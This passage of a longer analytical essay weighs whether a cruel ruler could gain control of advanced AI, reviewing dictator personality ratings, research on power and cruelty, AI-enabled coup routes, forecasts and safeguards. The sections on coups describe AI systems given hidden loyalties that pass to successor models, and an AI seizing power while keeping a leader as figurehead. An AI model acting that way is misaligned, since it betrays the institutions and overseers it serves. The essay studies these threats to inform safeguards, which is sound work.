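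| Ruler | Who rated him | Agreement between raters across the 14 disorders | Sadism (T score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolf Hitler | Five historians | 0.55 (median) | 76 |
| Saddam Hussein | Eleven Iraqis who had known him, for a median of 24 years | 0.57 (mean) | 81 |
| Kim Jong-il | One South Korean psychiatrist | Not applicable | 81 |

Coolidge, Davis and Segal (2007) wrote to 19 historians for *Understanding Madmen*, and eight replied. Three of those declined, one because he felt he would be guessing at too many of the answers. The five who took part gave Hitler sadism scores of 68, 74, 74, 81 and 83, four of which are above the threshold of 70.

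They agreed much less about some of the other disorders. Their scores for passive-aggressive personality ranged from 38, well below average, to 82. Three thought Hitler was not comfortable being a man. Many of the questionnaire's items cover things no historian could know, so anyone who completes it has to fill the gaps with a general impression.

Coolidge and colleagues describe the agreement as strong, and the median correlation over all 38 scales was 0.72. On the personality disorders alone it was 0.55, and one historian's answers correlated at only 0.24 on average with those of the other four. A correlation of 0.55 to 0.57 means that two raters typically shared roughly a third of the variation in their answers. Coolidge had found similar agreement, 0.56, when he asked three sisters in their seventies to rate their mother, his grandmother, ten years after her death. This level of agreement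 is weak support for diagnosing a dictator, though it may be respectable for ratings within a family.

Agreement among the raters cannot show that they were right, because five historians who have read the same biographies will tend to share the same mistakes. Coolidge and colleagues suggested checking this by having Nazi sympathisers complete the questionnaire, to see whether even they described a disturbed man, but did not carry out the check.

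The former Iraqi nationals who rated Saddam are the best witnesses in these studies because they had known him, but as former nationals, many of them may have had reasons to hate him. Coolidge and Segal compared their ratings with those for Hitler and Kim in *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?* (2009). The same six disorders were rated highest for all three men: sadistic, paranoid, antisocial, narcissistic, schizoid and schizotypal.

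Kim's profile rests on one anonymous academic psychiatrist who had published on the political psychology of the two Koreas and was offered $100 for his time. With only one rater, readers cannot separate Kim's personality from the psychiatrist's opinion of him, and Coolidge and Segal say that the result must be treated cautiously. The paper also has small inconsistencies in its figures for Hitler. His sadism score is 76.8 in the text and 75.9 in the table, and his schizoid traits rank seventh in the text and fifth in the table. These errors change nothing important, but they make the exact scores less trustworthy.

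Nobody used the same questionnaire on a comparison group of dictators with milder reputations, so it is impossible to tell whether the six disorders describe these three men or how educated people expect a tyrant to be.

The closest thing to a direct test of a ruling group took place at Nuremberg after the war, where psychologists gave the leading Nazi defendants intelligence and inkblot tests. According to a later analysis that Coolidge and colleagues summarise, the 21 defendants had no pathological trait in common. Their one striking similarity was high intelligence, with 17 of them in roughly the top 5 percent. Inkblots are a poor measure of sadism, so the results can't rule it out in any of the defendants, but they don't support the idea that the leaders of a cruel regime share a single cruel personality type.

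### Fourteen leaders with autocratic tendencies

In *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, Nai and Toros (2020) used more than 1,800 scholars' ratings of 157 politicians who had competed in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019. They classed 14 as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte and Donald Trump, because political and media observers often described them that way. About six scholars rated each politician, answering two questions per trait on a scale from 0 to 4.

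| Trait | 14 autocrats | All 143 others | Others on the right only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The difference in psychopathy is large, about 1.2 standard deviations. The paper gives 0.67, but it used a formula meant for two groups of equal size. The difference is much smaller when the autocrats are compared with other right-wing politicians. All 14 autocrats were on the right and the scholars leaned slightly to the left, so part of the difference may reflect political dislike. Nai and Toros believe critics exaggerate this kind of bias.

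They asked the scholars only about personality and decided separately who counted as an autocrat, to keep the two judgements independent. This helps less than it seems to, because the scholars also read the news and are likely to think a politician callous if journalists call him a strongman.

The study also provides little evidence about the kind of ruler in premise 1. Every politician in it had competed in an election, and the sample did not include China, North Korea or Venezuela. High narcissism scores were not limited to strongmen, since Emmanuel Macron also scored above 3.5. Nai and Toros did not measure sadism.

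### Living politicians and the Goldwater rule

Hardly anyone else has measured it. Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates*, searched for every English-language study since 2002 of dark traits in real politicians and found 40. Half covered only the United States, and most of the rest dealt with elections in democracies. Eighty percent relied at least partly on evidence from third parties such as academics or voters.

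Only five of the 40 studies measured sadism. Three were the Colorado studies of Hitler, Saddam and Kim. In the other two, American voters rated Trump, and in one they also rated Joe Biden. No study measured sadism in Stalin, Mao, Pol Pot or either Assad.

The Colorado scores are harder to interpret in light of one of the American studies, in which 219 voters rated Trump on a short form of Coolidge's questionnaire. Hillary Clinton's voters placed him in the 99th percentile for sadistic personality disorder, and Trump's own voters placed him in the 98th. On a bell curve, those percentiles correspond to T scores of about 73 and 71, slightly below the historians' 76 for Hitler. The two versions of the questionnaire may not be strictly comparable. Still, if an elected politician's supporters can give him a score close to Hitler's, a high score given from a distance is a poor guide to what a ruler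 would do to a prisoner.

Ratings of living politicians are best treated as perceptions. In surveys from 2018 to 2020, strong Democrats rated Trump's Machiavellianism at 6.5 on average, and strong Republicans rated it at 3.8. In 2012, Twitter users' views of Barack Obama's and Mitt Romney's Machiavellianism shifted after prominent campaign events, though neither candidate's personality can have changed much in those weeks.

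The American Psychiatric Association forbids its members to give a professional opinion on a public figure's mental health unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. It adopted this rule in 1973, and the rule became known as the Goldwater rule, after Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964. During that campaign the magazine *Fact* asked American psychiatrists whether he was psychologically fit for the office. More than 2,400 replied, and nearly half of those said he was not. The magazine printed some of their comments, one of which referred to his "megalomaniacal, grandiose omnipotence". Goldwater lost the election, sued for libel and won.

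Defenders of the rule say that armchair diagnoses are inaccurate and unfair to their subjects. Some psychiatrists have objected that it silences the people best qualified to warn the public about a dangerous leader. The rule does not stop historians, voters or psychologists from rating anyone. Smith and colleagues cite the view that it covers only public statements by American psychiatrists about living people. The psychiatrist who rated Kim during his lifetime was South Korean and anonymous.

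### Do cruel people seek and win power?

If the ratings are roughly right and autocrats are higher in dark traits than other people, one explanation is that people with these traits want power more and are better at getting it.

There is fair evidence that people with dark traits want power more. All four traits of the dark tetrad correlate with the motivation to gain power, narcissism and psychopathy most strongly. In anonymous questionnaires, 1,632 candidates for German state parliaments rated themselves on a short scale of dark traits. They scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a scale from 1 to 5. This is one of the few results that do not depend on outsiders' opinions. But running for a state parliament is very different from ruling a dictatorship, most candidates lose, and the scale measured spitefulness instead of sadism.

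It is less clear whether such people also win. Across several dozen elections, a candidate whom experts rated one point higher in psychopathy received about 6 percent more of the vote. But American voters tended to reject the candidate in whom they saw more dark traits. Outside politics, a review of 16 samples estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5 percent in the general population and 12.9 percent in certain professional groups, including managers and executives. The impulsive side of psychopathy is associated with prison, psychiatric admissions and homelessness, so the people who rise are more likely to be callous and self-controlled.

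Selection for dark traits should be stronger in a dictatorship. Althaus and Baumann point out that people reluctant to betray and murder are at a considerable disadvantage where there is no rule of law. This argument is persuasive about callousness but less so about sadism, because an ambitious official needs to be willing to have a rival killed but gains nothing from enjoying it. A taste for cruelty might even hold the official back by wasting time and making enemies.

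Selection for the other dark traits would still make rulers a little more sadistic on average, since the traits are correlated. Suppose, for illustration, that narcissism and sadism correlate at 0.3, and that rulers are on average one standard deviation more narcissistic than the public. Rulers would then average 0.3 standard deviations above the public in sadism. Extreme sadists, meaning people more than two standard deviations above the public's average, would make up about 4.5 percent of rulers, compared with 2.3 percent of everyone else.

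### Does power make people cruel?

Another explanation is that rulers start out fairly normal and power changes them. In an experiment that Samuel Bendahan and colleagues published in 2015, participants led small groups in a game for real money. Leaders could choose payouts that gave themselves more but reduced the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers and more freedom of choice. In a second experiment with 240 people, the more honest participants behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from corruption as the game went on.

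In a 2018 study by Aleksandra Cislak and colleagues, people who had power over others were more aggressive and exploitative, but people who felt in control of their own lives were less so. High office usually brings both, although a dictator who constantly fears a coup may have enormous power over others and little sense of control.

These studies concern greed and bullying, and neither shows that power creates a taste for pain. In Stanley Milgram's famous experiments in the 1960s, most participants gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. In a less well-known version, Milgram let 40 participants choose the strength of the shock. Nearly all of them stayed at low levels, so an hour of complete power over a stranger did not make most of them cruel. Two went beyond the point at which the victim protested vehemently, though nothing required them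 to.

Power may therefore release sadism more often than it creates it. Someone who would always have enjoyed hurting others gains the opportunity to do so, with fewer people around who might object. If power only releases cruelty, the danger depends heavily on who first gains control of advanced AI, whereas if power creates cruelty, even a kind person with that control could become dangerous after some decades of rule.

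Some historical evidence weighs against the strongest version of the corruption theory. Khrushchev and Gorbachev held Stalin's office and broadly shared his ideology, but did far less harm. Althaus and Baumann add rulers such as Marcus Aurelius and Juan Carlos I of Spain, who enacted relatively good policies within autocratic systems. But none of these men had a machine that could replace their officials and soldiers, so their cases don't show what wholly unchecked power would do.

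### Do raters infer cruelty from the crimes?

There may also be much less to explain, because anyone who knows that Hitler murdered millions of people will hesitate to give him a low score for sadism, whatever they know about his private feelings.

Coolidge and colleagues saw this danger and told the historians to describe Hitler between the ages of 18 and 43, before he became chancellor in 1933. If followed, this instruction would have ruled out both the effects of power and the influence of his later crimes. But they conceded afterwards that the historians most likely could not separate the younger man from the older one.

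A better test would use opinions from people who did not yet know what a ruler would do. Such people were often reassured. Neville Chamberlain believed for far too long that Hitler was sincere, and Harry Truman had the impression that Stalin would keep his agreements. Politicians sometimes praise a dictator for tactical reasons, and a dictator may hide his character well. But if the signs of malevolence were as plain as a T score of 81 suggests, more of the people who negotiated with these men should have noticed them.

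In 1943 the American psychologist Henry Murray wrote a confidential profile of Hitler for US intelligence. He knew about the war but knew much less about the extermination camps than later historians. He placed Hitler's overall personality within the normal range, but in the same report said he had all the classic symptoms of schizophrenia. Murray correctly predicted that Hitler would kill himself if defeat became certain. It seems a careful observer could anticipate what Hitler would do without a coherent account of what was wrong with him.

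Hindsight probably explains much of the scores for Hitler, Saddam and Kim, which makes those scores nearly useless as additional evidence. If a historian rates Hitler as sadistic because of the hangings at Plötzensee, the rating adds nothing to what we already knew from the hangings. Ratings can also preserve mistakes, because a historian who accepts the poorly supported story about Hitler and the execution film will give him a higher score for sadism.

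The three explanations can all be partly true. The evidence for selection is strongest for narcissism and callousness, because it includes politicians' self-reports. Nearly all the evidence for sadism in rulers is opinion formed after their crimes. The survey of the public is a sounder basis for premise 1, since it suggests that among enough rulers, some will want certain people to suffer, even if power neither attracts cruel people nor makes people cruel.

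### Does it matter who rules?

A ruler's personality matters only if a different ruler would have acted differently. Many historians give more weight to war, ideology and institutions, and Althaus and Baumann agree that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities.

In 2005, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether individual leaders affect economic growth. They studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths is more or less random, whereas a country may change its leader for other reasons when its economy is already in trouble. Growth shifted after these deaths by more than chance would explain. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints, and there was no clear effect in democracies.

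In a later paper they compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, because the outcome is often a matter of luck. When assassins killed an autocrat, the country was more likely to move towards democracy than when the attempt failed.

The economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings have argued that a country's growth under a leader is a poor guide to what that leader contributed, because growth varies so much for other reasons. A leader's effect on growth is also only indirect evidence of their effect on cruelty. Still, it would be surprising if an autocrat could change the growth rate of a whole economy but had no influence on what happened in the regime's prisons.

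Stalin's death from a stroke in March 1953 is a natural experiment of the same kind. Within about a month, his successors had announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, and Beria had ordered the security police to stop torturing people under interrogation. The ideology, the camps and most of the officials were the same as before. Beria, the former party chief in Georgia, had a reputation for personal cruelty as bad as anyone's in the Soviet leadership, but he was competing for power and wanted to look like a reformer.

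## How a cruel or vengeful ruler could gain control of advanced AI

Stalin's successors could change course within weeks because he had died and they held the offices he had depended on. A ruler with advanced AI might depend on far fewer people and rule for much longer than a human lifetime. Premise 2 is that someone with the wishes described in premise 1 becomes such a ruler.

To control advanced AI, a ruler would need to run it on computers the regime held, give it orders that nobody else could veto, and be able to count on it to obey. Access alone would not be enough, because a foreign supplier could cut it off or refuse certain orders. An existing ruler could acquire such AI, or someone who already controlled it could use it to become a ruler.

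### Who has the strongest AI in late 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest models sold to the public come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. In Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models on one independent index.

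The United States is also tightening its rules on chips. Chinese laboratories had been using advanced AI chips in other countries without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a US licence for such chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The US government can also cut off foreign users directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June 2026. A foreign dictator who relied on rented American AI could suddenly lose it. But a government that can decide so quickly who may use a private company's best models would also be dangerous under a bad president.

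The number of leading developers may shrink because training costs keep rising, governments may merge projects for security reasons, and a company whose AI could do AI research might get far ahead of its rivals. But 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that strong commercial competition could keep good models widely distributed, and that a burst of AI-driven research might slow down and let other developers catch up.

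### North Korea, Iran and Russia

North Korea has gone furthest in punishing families, but its AI is far behind. In November 2026 it exhibited Fountain of Wisdom, apparently the country's first chatbot, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026). It answers questions in Korean and English. *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a warning that users should ask only about science and technology and avoid "uncultured questions".

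AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) reports that Kim Jong-un called for "absolute superiority" in drone technology at a display of attack drones in late October. HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #11* (2026) mentions possible advances in AI that would help North Korea watch its citizens, even though the country apparently cannot obtain advanced chips.

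North Korea is much better at stealing. Its hackers probably used AI to help rob the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in what Harrison Dupré calls possibly the most lucrative heist in history. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes AI as a natural choice for a regime that has long sought tools with a large effect for their cost.

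Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Two Russian companies, Sberbank and Yandex, have built their own language models. But since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions have kept Russia from legally buying the best chips, and many of its programmers have left. Iran, which is also under sanctions, showed a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. UN investigators reported that month that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to enforce its rules on women's dress. This kind of surveillance requires far less than frontier AI. There is no public evidence that either country can train a model close to the best American or Chinese ones.

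### How AI could replace human supporters

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The fullest study of what might happen if AI removed that need is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power using AI in place of human supporters.

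The three researchers consider AI that outperforms top human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can also control robots. They think AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, if the systems by then used computation as efficiently as the human brain does. They identify three risk factors.

**AI loyal to one leader.** Developers could train an AI to obey one person from the start, whereas a ruler has to earn and keep a soldier's allegiance. A ruler could gain this kind of control without anyone planning a coup. Suppose an army hurries to deploy AI-controlled robots during a crisis, and its engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots might then obey an illegal order from the head of state. Training them well is also hard, because they must refuse to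 carry out a coup without refusing every doubtful order, which would make them useless in a war.

**Hidden loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass a hidden loyalty on until it reached systems in government or the armed forces. In 2025 its researchers judged that giving a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing would be very difficult. They expected this to become easier as AI improved, though detection methods would improve too.

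If only a few people could use the best AI, they might out-plan or out-hack everyone else. This risk is hard to avoid because companies have good reasons to restrict dangerous models. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model was good at hacking. It gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, early access so they could repair their defences. This was a sensible precaution, but it left one private company to decide who could use the model to protect themselves.

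Each factor can strengthen the others. In a fictional scenario from Forethought, the US government puts a scientist called Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has every later system, including the army's, secretly built to be loyal to him. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, Reeves, who is not cruel, has robots surround the White House because he believes this will prevent a disaster.

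### An existing dictator

A dictator who already controls the army and the courts has the fewest steps left to take. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson says that leaders in countries such as China and Russia have already taken perhaps half the necessary steps. He finds it worryingly likely that they could use their existing power to place AI loyal to them throughout society, and says that preventing this sometimes feels hopeless.

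China is the only autocracy that could now build such AI itself. In later work on fanaticism, Althaus and others consider the Chinese government authoritarian but pragmatic. For Premise 2 to hold, there would have to be a future Chinese leader with a much stronger desire for revenge, or a Chinese company willing to supply the AI to a foreign ruler who had one.

Other dictators would have to buy or steal advanced AI. American companies could refuse to sell it to them, or could sell AI that will not help to concentrate power, but Davidson expects China eventually to sell powerful AI to autocracies that want it. A dictator could steal a model by copying its files, but would still need enough chips and electricity to run it, and factories to build robot soldiers. North Korea, for example, could steal a model far more easily than it could run a million copies of it.

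A dictator could also download an open-weight model. If these models stay some months behind the best ones, AI that can replace soldiers and officials will become freely available months after a leading company first builds it, unless developers stop publishing them before then. Premise 2 does not require a ruler to be ahead of anyone. A regime could be years behind the United States and still have enough AI to control its own population.

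### An elected leader

Mature democracies almost never have coups, and 80,000 Hours notes that few slide all the way into dictatorship. But an elected leader has an advantage over other plotters because he already has lawful authority over the army and the civil service, and he can present AI that obeys him as respecting the voters' choice.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president replaces officials with AI that puts presidential orders first and only minimally checks whether they are legal. Some officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow the replacements. The president can then use AI around the clock for surveillance, propaganda and finding weaknesses in the constitution. Hitler took a similar legal route in 1933. Less than two months after he became chancellor, parliament gave his government the power to make laws without it. He needed other parties' votes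 and the cooperation of thousands of judges, policemen and civil servants. AI could make much of that cooperation unnecessary.

A ruler may gain control gradually. In an interview that Qureshi introduces, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved at human speed will restrain someone with a huge, fast AI workforce. Elections might continue but decide very little. 80,000 Hours adds that governments now need healthy, productive citizens who pay taxes, but would need them less if AI companies supplied most of the revenue.

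### Officers, officials and hackers

A traditional coup depends on what soldiers expect each other to do. An officer who thinks the rest of the army will stay loyal has good reason to stay loyal too. A 2026 essay also called *Extreme power concentration* argues that this protects democracies because a plotter must persuade many people, and that AI loyal to the plotter would remove that need.

A few battalions of robots might be enough for a coup, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. Outsiders could also try to hack these robots, particularly if many of the robots shared the same weaknesses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack, unlike a bomb, could give the attacker control of an automated army instead of just destroying it.

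Davidson stresses that an automated army would contain hundreds of AI systems from different suppliers, running different equipment and interacting in complicated ways. Making all of them answer to one person might be impossible. Militaries also take precautions against foreign spies, and some of these would help against domestic plotters too.

### The head of an AI company

The head of an AI company would start with the best technology but no army. A hidden loyalty or a large lead in hacking could make up for the lack of an army. Davidson thinks company heads have few effective checks on them and will probably want somewhat more influence than they have.

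Davidson is much less sure that any of them would take an outrageous step such as building in a hidden loyalty. Other people might notice it, and the government might have introduced safeguards by then. The plotter would also have to trust that the AI was on his side. An executive who doubted this would be reluctant to spread the AI through the armed forces, although Davidson expects many companies to do so anyway.

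This route depends more on one person's character than the other routes do, because so few people are in a position to attempt it. If a handful of executives have the opportunity, quite likely none of them wants to torment anyone. But nobody has tested them for sadism, and the public doesn't elect them.

### A decent ruler with a worse successor

Someone with good intentions could also take control of AI and leave it to someone worse. Lenin built a state in which one party held all the power, then became too ill to decide who would lead it. In January 1923 he dictated a note that called Stalin too rude and urged his comrades to remove him as general secretary, but they kept Stalin in the post.

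AI could make a cruel successor more dangerous. Lenin's heirs had to win over the party and the police, but an AI system trained to obey whoever holds an office would obey the next holder at once. It might also obey a thief who impersonated its rightful user.

A ruler who planned to live forever, or who left AI in place to pursue his goals after his death, would avoid the problem of a worse successor. But if he was already vengeful, there would be no hope of a better one either. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed Hitler and Pol Pot. AI might stop both death and foreign invasion from ending a vengeful ruler's control.

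### Would the AI obey?

All these routes assume that the AI does what its owner wants. If developers never learn to make very capable AI obey, a would-be dictator might cause the AI to seize power instead. The AI might even keep the human leader as a figurehead who believed he was in charge.

Replies to *AI-enabled coups*, the online post announcing the Forethought study, include an unusual argument that a human takeover might be a good thing. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. If a human takeover also made an AI takeover impossible, it could be worth having whenever the risk of an AI takeover was above 10 percent. One answer is that the AI in a successful coup would have handed power back to the plotter, which suggests that it was obedient and that the danger of an AI takeover was already low. The coup would then mostly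 have prevented futures in which nobody took over.

The argument fails for the kind of ruler in premise 1. A ruler who kept minds in torment could produce a worse outcome than an AI that killed everyone, because extinction would at least end human suffering. Who controls AI therefore matters more as companies get better at making it obey.

### Published estimates

In one interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that one or two of the necessary steps were each less than 50 percent likely. Two steps at 40 percent each would give 16 percent, and he wondered whether to go higher because a president and a company head could each attempt a coup. The notes to another interview with him, Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, give 10 percent over the next 30 years.

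Larger surveys covered broader questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, including the risk that AI would concentrate power and wealth. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in May and June 2026 about democracies turning authoritarian. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US* collects forecasts from October 2025, including one from the forecasting site Metaculus.

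| Source | What might happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AXRP | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from AI concentrating power, by 2030 | 18%, or 11% with practical countermeasures |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Two of eight large democracies turn authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid | About 25% |
| Metaculus forecast | The United States is no longer a democracy by 2030 | 25% |

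These figures cannot be averaged because they describe different events. Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic and included unfair distribution of AI's benefits in their category, so much of their 18 percent covers outcomes other than coups. The Metaculus forecast includes events in which AI plays no part. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest to isolating the effect of AI, because when not asked to assume rapid progress, its median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay roughly the same.

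None of the forecasters had to say whether the person in charge would be cruel. If Davidson's 10 percent is right and one successful plotter in twenty wanted to keep enemies in pain, the chance of such a person taking over the United States would be half a percent. The one-in-twenty figure is a guess and could easily be too low, since people willing to stage a coup are probably more callous than average. Davidson's estimate also leaves out existing dictatorships, which he considers more vulnerable.

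Surveys of how worried people are provide weaker evidence than forecasts. *Survey of AI safety leaders* found in February 2026 that 43 of 59 respondents wanted more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans. One critic objected that the organisers had invited like-minded people and circulated memos promoting that topic. A 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts found widespread fear that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, which is a much milder worry than a coup.

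### Why cruel regimes may lose

Althaus and his later co-authors count three authoritarian governments as clearly fanatical: Iran's, North Korea's and the Taliban's in Afghanistan. Together these countries have about 2 percent of the world's population and 0.5 percent of its economic output. Liberal democracies have roughly 75 percent of global output, and all the companies with the strongest AI models are in one of them.

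Fanatical regimes also tend to harm themselves. Nazi officials dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics" and drove out scientists who later helped their enemies. An AI forced to agree with false doctrines might likewise be worse at research. Fanatics also find it hard to keep allies. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for less than two years before Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

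These handicaps take time to have an effect, so such regimes should fall further behind the later advanced AI arrives. But AI has recently progressed faster than almost all forecasters expected, which may leave little time for this to happen. That may not help today's fanatical regimes much, because they start so far behind. It would matter more if fanatics captured a country that was already ahead.

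A lead could also become permanent. If output doubles every year, a country three months ahead of another has about 19 percent more output. If growth speeds up until output doubles every three months, the same lead means twice the output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this kind of reasoning to show how a small early advantage could become overwhelming even if every country followed the same growth path. Such an advantage would leave North Korea hopelessly behind. It would also make a coup in the leading country far more dangerous, because whoever seized that country might then dominate the rest.

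### Why they may not

The economic strength of today's fanatical regimes is a poor guide to who will have power in twenty years. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded. Lenin, Mao and Iran's revolutionaries all took power by force, and people who are certain of their cause and willing to kill for it have an advantage in violent struggles for power. A single such group could gain control of advanced AI by taking over a country that already had it.

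A dogmatic state can also be practical about weapons. Stalin's government promoted false theories of biology, but it let its physicists build an atomic bomb and gave them plans that spies had stolen from the American programme. They tested their first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. A ruler who needed AI badly enough could give AI engineers the same freedom.

A ruler who lost the race to build advanced AI might still keep power at home. North Korea's government has survived with a tiny economy, partly because its nuclear weapons deter invasion. Metaculus forecasters gave a 74 percent chance that several powers would share control of the most advanced AI, with none dominating the world. In that case a cruel regime could survive indefinitely in its own territory, while richer neighbours condemned its actions but did not intervene. A ruler with 1 percent of the world's resources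 could still run punishment simulations on an enormous scale.

The optimistic case is therefore weakest against the version of premise 2 in which a ruler holds a small territory for a very long time. An existing tyranny would only have to last until good AI is cheap, and foreign governments would have to tolerate it afterwards. The ruler wouldn't need a brilliant coup or a lead in research.

### Safeguards for each route

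| Route | Safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dictator | Protecting models from theft, controlling chips, limiting what exported AI will do | Open-weight models and rival sellers |
| Elected leader | Government AI that puts the law above any official, with oversight by courts and parliament | The leader may appoint the overseers |
| Officers or officials | Several suppliers of military AI, and a rule that no one person can direct enough of it for a coup | Pressure to drop the rules in a war |
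| Company head | Outside audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the best AI for several independent groups | Auditors may have much weaker AI than the company |
| Worse successor | Limited terms and no permanent transfer of authority | The first holder has to accept them |

Some of these measures conflict. Keeping the strongest AI in a single guarded project would make it harder to steal, because thieves would have fewer places to attack, but the project's director could more easily take control of it. Sharing the AI among several groups makes it harder for one of them to seize power. Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project could be safer than the present situation, in which the companies face few constraints, but he prefers several regulated projects that can check one another.

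A leader who already has enough power can abolish most safeguards, though Forethought argues that some would be difficult for one person to remove, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never think of trying. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* raised the possibility that politicians who fear a coup will install their own allies to supervise AI companies. Each side would then be preparing to seize power to prevent the other from doing so.

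### Screening leaders for malevolence

Most of these safeguards are meant to prevent anybody from having too much power. Althaus and Baumann also suggest developing better measures of dark traits, so that people with those traits can be kept from power. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* gives the example of making "non-malevolence" a condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful new technologies.

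Candidates can fake their answers to the existing questionnaires, and even a much better test would make many mistakes because extreme cases are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and a test detects 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It would flag 16 dangerous people and 98 harmless ones, so only about one in seven flagged candidates would be dangerous. A flag might justify a closer look at a candidate's record, but it would be a poor reason to bar someone from office.

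Whoever controlled a test for malevolence could misuse it. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed healthy dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and sent them to hospital, and a government could as easily label its opponents malevolent. Voters might also reasonably object to psychologists deciding whom they can elect.

Screening leaders for sadism suits AI companies better than parliaments. Companies and governments already check the backgrounds of people who handle secrets, and a board could ask former colleagues how a candidate treats subordinates without claiming to diagnose anyone. Screening would still miss a fanatic who takes no pleasure in cruelty. It also wouldn't stop a dictator already in office, because the dictator would choose the examiners.

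## What has limited the cruelty of past rulers

Premise 5 is that nothing stops the ruler from acting on the wish to make simulated enemies suffer. In the past, rulers' cruelty was usually limited, at least partly. Even a dictator who chose his own examiners needed other people to carry out his orders, and staff refused or broke down. Prisoners died, secrets got out, and eventually the ruler died too. But some of these limits were weaker than they look, which affects how much difference advanced AI would make.

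### The policemen who refused to shoot

*One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) describes a massacre in which the killers had a real choice. It draws on interrogations of 210 former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men. Most were working-class draftees from Hamburg, with an average age of 39. In July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, received orders to have the battalion shoot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and old people in the Polish village of Józefów.

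Trapp was in tears when he gave his men their orders. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. A lieutenant had asked for other work the day before and got it. During the shooting, more men asked to stop, hid among the trucks or missed on purpose. Most carried on until dusk, and by then they had killed everyone they had orders to kill.

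Browning (2024) estimates in *Ordinary Men* that perhaps 10 percent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers. Those who refused faced fairly mild consequences. Some got extra guard duty and no promotion, while one, a timber merchant, went home to Hamburg and rose in the police there. Browning adds that in hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant could document a case of dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

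The massacre at Józefów suggests that refusal stops a ruler only when so many people refuse that he cannot replace them. The men there had permission to refuse, but the massacre went ahead anyway because their commander could spare a fifth of them.

But the men who did kill were less useful to a cruel ruler than their numbers suggest. Browning divides the battalion into a core of increasingly eager killers, a larger group who shot when told to but did not look for chances to kill, and a minority who refused or evaded. Some men in the middle group spared people when nobody was watching. Only the eager killers, who were a minority, would have done more than their orders required. One of them, a 48-year-old reserve lieutenant whom Browning calls Gnade, took pleasure in killing.

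### Why the SS turned to gas vans

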